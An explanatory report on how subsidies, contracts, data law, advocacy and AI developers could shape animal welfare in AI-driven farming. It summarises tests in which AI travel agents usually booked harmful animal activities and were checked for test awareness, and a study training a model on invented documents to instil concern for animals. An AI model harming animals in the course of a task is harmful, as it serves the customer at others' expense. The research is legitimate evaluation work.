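The US government is preparing to pay for more farm technology. The House of Representatives passed the *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (H.R. 7567) on 30 April 2026. According to the House Agriculture Committee, the bill adds precision agriculture to the practices for which EQIP, a conservation programme, can pay 90% of the cost, instead of the 75% it can normally pay. At those rates, a farmer's share of a $40,000 system would fall from $10,000 to $4,000.

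The bill is not yet law. The Senate's agriculture committee reported its own version on 16 September (Congressional Research Service, *The 2026 Farm Bill*, 2026). Leaders of both committees released an agreed text on 6 December and urged Congress to pass it by the end of the year (Reuters, *US lawmakers agree on farm bill text*, 2026). Congress had until 11 December to pass it with a funding package, according to *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026). On 7 December, *2026 Farm Bill Proposal* (McEowen, 2026) advised farmers not to rely on the bill yet. The text published by the Senate Agriculture Committee also has a section on loans for precision agriculture.

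The 90% clause in the House bill covers only technology that helps farmers carry out conservation practices, and it doesn't mention animal welfare. This probably favours a feeding system that reduces nitrogen in manure, which fits easily into a conservation programme, over a camera that finds lame cows.

The subsidy could pay for most of a camera, but it wouldn't change what the equipment optimizes, because a farmer who would lose $3.40 by treating a lame broiler would still lose $3.40. Congress could attach conditions, for example that subsidized systems monitor lameness and that farms report what they did about it. Those reports would add information, but the objective would change if farms received a larger payment when their animals became less lame.

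Section 12006 of the House bill, an earlier version, would also have removed limits by stopping states from banning the sale of meat from cruelly confined animals raised elsewhere, according to the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*. It was aimed at California's Proposition 12, which defines cruel confinement as preventing an animal from lying down, standing up, fully extending its limbs or turning around freely. Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* (2026) reports that the proposal has failed. State sales bans, which affect farms far outside the state, therefore remain one of the strongest American limits on what automated farms can do.

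### What buyers can put in a contract

American chicken companies already give their growers an objective. In the usual contract, the company owns the birds, supplies the feed, and pays more to growers whose birds cost less to produce than those of other growers delivering at about the same time. A grower who buys a climate controller will set it to keep that cost down. If the company also paid for healthy feet and legs, the same grower would have a reason to change the settings, without anyone having to redesign the controller.

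Requiring farms to install monitoring is a weaker step. M&S is doing this on its dairy farms, and the scores could help its farmers and vets, but they would change what a farm aims for only if they affected its milk price or contract renewal. Certifiers more often set limits, such as Red Tractor's rule on killing calves and RSPCA Assured's ban on shock-collar fencing. Food companies that sign the Better Chicken Commitment promise outside audits and yearly public reports, but the pledge is voluntary, so a company that misses its deadline risks only its reputation.

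Publishing results can discourage farms from looking for problems. Suppose two farms each have 200 lame cows. One installs a camera and finds 160 of them, while the other relies on its staff and finds 60. If a retailer publishes these figures, the farm with the camera looks worse. The retailer could avoid this by requiring the same monitoring on every farm, or by having vets score a sample of cows at each.

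Contracts between farmers and suppliers largely determine who controls the data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of a connected machine the right to obtain the data it generates and share it with others. A dairy farmer can ask a collar company to send a cow's movement readings to a vet or certifier. But the right covers raw and lightly processed data and generally excludes conclusions the company's software draws from it, so the company may keep the lameness score, which the vet would most like to see.

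The Data Act also doesn't give welfare inspectors access to the data for routine inspections, because public authorities can demand data from companies only in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. A law on farm inspections could give them access, and a retailer can require access in its contracts. Until one of these happens, the data mostly go to the people who already decide how the animals live.

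### Should advocates restrict the technology or support better suppliers?

Some animal advocates want a campaign to restrict AI precision farming on intensive farms. They accept that its effect on each animal is uncertain, but they expect cheaper production to increase the number of animals and make things worse overall. They also argue that lifting a restriction later would be easier than removing installed equipment.

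The argument from numbers is weaker if the effect on demand is small. Suppose every broiler's life is bad on balance and AI leads people to eat 1.7% more chicken, as in the estimate based on better feeding. Total suffering would still fall if monitoring reduced each bird's suffering by more than about 1.7%. If robots halved farm costs and people ate 22% more chicken, each bird's suffering would have to fall by more than 18%. Supporters of a restriction therefore have a much better case against a technology that greatly reduces farm costs than against a cough monitor.

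Advocates have also suggested banning AI models above a certain size on large intensive farms. This could easily ban the wrong products. A controller that rations a broiler's feed needs only a small model to predict the bird's weight the next day, whereas software that recognizes a limp on video needs a much larger one. The ban could remove the lameness camera and allow the feed controller. Restricting uses instead, as Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose, avoids this problem, because a rule against raising stocking densities applies whatever software a farm runs.

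Supporters think a restriction is politically possible because the meat industry has not yet lobbied much on AI policy and some people with influence over that policy care about animals. Many of the systems are also not yet in use, so a restriction would reduce the industry's future profits more than its present ones. The best counterargument is that the industry would start lobbying as soon as a serious proposal appeared, as it did over cages in Europe. The farm bill also suggests that Congress is more inclined to pay for the technology than to restrict it.

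The rival proposal is to help suppliers that care about welfare win the market first. Farms keep equipment for years, so early sales matter, and subsidies could cover 75 or 90% of the price. Advocates could help these suppliers coordinate, qualify for public money and reach farmers.

A supplier has to sell what farms will buy. A camera built to score how pigs walk can also weigh them, and after a few years the weighing may bring in most of the revenue. Advocates who funded the supplier would then have helped to entrench intensive farming, as critics of the technology warn. They could reduce this risk by requiring the company to publish how many problems the system finds and never to advertise higher stocking densities. But these conditions would hold only as long as the company needed their money.

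Advocates could pay for the missing trials of whether lameness cameras improve cows' welfare. Suppliers have little reason to fund them because the results might disappoint. If the cows did no better, the case for restriction would be stronger, and if they did much better, retailers would have grounds to demand the cameras.

### General AI models as buyers and advisers

General-purpose AI models can advise a farmer on feed or a caterer on menus, and as agents they can also place orders. Their developers could therefore influence decisions about animals well beyond those made with farm software. There is little direct evidence about how the models handle farm purchases, but Brazilek and colleagues have tested them on travel bookings.

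The researchers gave ten models the role of a travel agent that could search for activities and buy tickets. In each of 13 scenarios, a customer asked for an experience without mentioning animals, and the agent chose among six to eight options. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Two of the seven options, a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, counted as harmful. The others included a flamenco show and a cathedral rooftop tour. The researchers also swapped prices and ratings and reversed the order of the options, which produced 156 results per model.

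Random choice would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time, and none of the models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided them only 19% of the time. An AI judge found no sign of test awareness in 3,120 transcripts.

These results show that the models seldom put animals ahead of a good match unless someone tells them to, not that they prefer cruelty. The researchers deliberately made a harmful option the best match for each request, so an agent that only tried to please the customer would book it. Human travel agents might do the same, but nobody has tested them yet.

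All ten models improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, when their instructions said they worked for a fictional company whose brand favoured experiences that were good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, while GPT-4.1, one of the oldest, reached only 54%. The instructions didn't say which activities to avoid. This suggests that a caterer or supermarket could use a few sentences of instructions to change what its AI purchasing agent looks for, although the agent would also need reliable information about how suppliers treat their animals.

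The models' choices also varied with the activity. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They were more likely to avoid activities whose public coverage focused on animal welfare, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios. If the same pattern holds for food, a model would be least likely to avoid ordinary meat, which people seldom discuss as a welfare problem. The test included no farm purchases, so this is a guess.

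An earlier study, *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), supports this. The researchers showed 17 models 1,003 statements, such as a customer's praise for a pigskin jacket. They asked whether each statement was speciesist, meaning that it discriminated against animals because of their species, and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. The share classed as wrong was 49% for statements about fur and 28% for those about meat.

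Whether 34% is too low depends on one's view of eating meat, since a model gets full marks only if it condemns every statement. The study's other findings depend less on that view. The models often produced justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals, even though a pig can suffer as much as a dog. Newer models in the study weren't consistently more critical than older ones, and developers have released many more since.

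### Can developers train models to care about animals?

Developers could try to build concern for animals into a model, so that this concern doesn't depend on each company's instructions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained one copy on about 2,500 invented documents, such as institutional reports, which linked AI assistants with compassion for animals and described welfare-conscious choices as successful. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They tested both copies on 26 questions about situations involving animals, and used another AI model to grade the answers. They then gave both copies ordinary training unrelated to animals.

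| Ordinary training examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better at first, but their advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples. Commercial developers use far more than that, so they would probably have to repeat the animal training or add it late. The comparison also favoured the documents because they contained about 27 times as much relevant text. In a separate comparison, the animal training also made the model more compassionate towards people, and the researchers found no loss of ability or safety. Both researchers work for a group that promotes compassion in AI, and no one has checked the AI grader against human experts.

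AI developers' published rules give animals a small role at most. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes the interests of non-human beings among the many things Claude should weigh, but doesn't specify how much they count against what a customer wants. OpenAI's Model Spec is organized mainly around the instructions of developers and users and the interests of humanity. Developers could require a model to mention serious harm to animals when it gives farm advice, which would give farmers more information. They could also forbid it from helping design certain kinds of confinement, though a farmer could turn to another model, including an open one that nobody supervises.

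Training a general model to give weight to animals' interests would change what a system optimizes for only where that model makes the decisions. The feed controller in a broiler house works from a target weight and a predicted response to feed, so training a chatbot to give weight to chickens' interests would not change how the controller feeds them.
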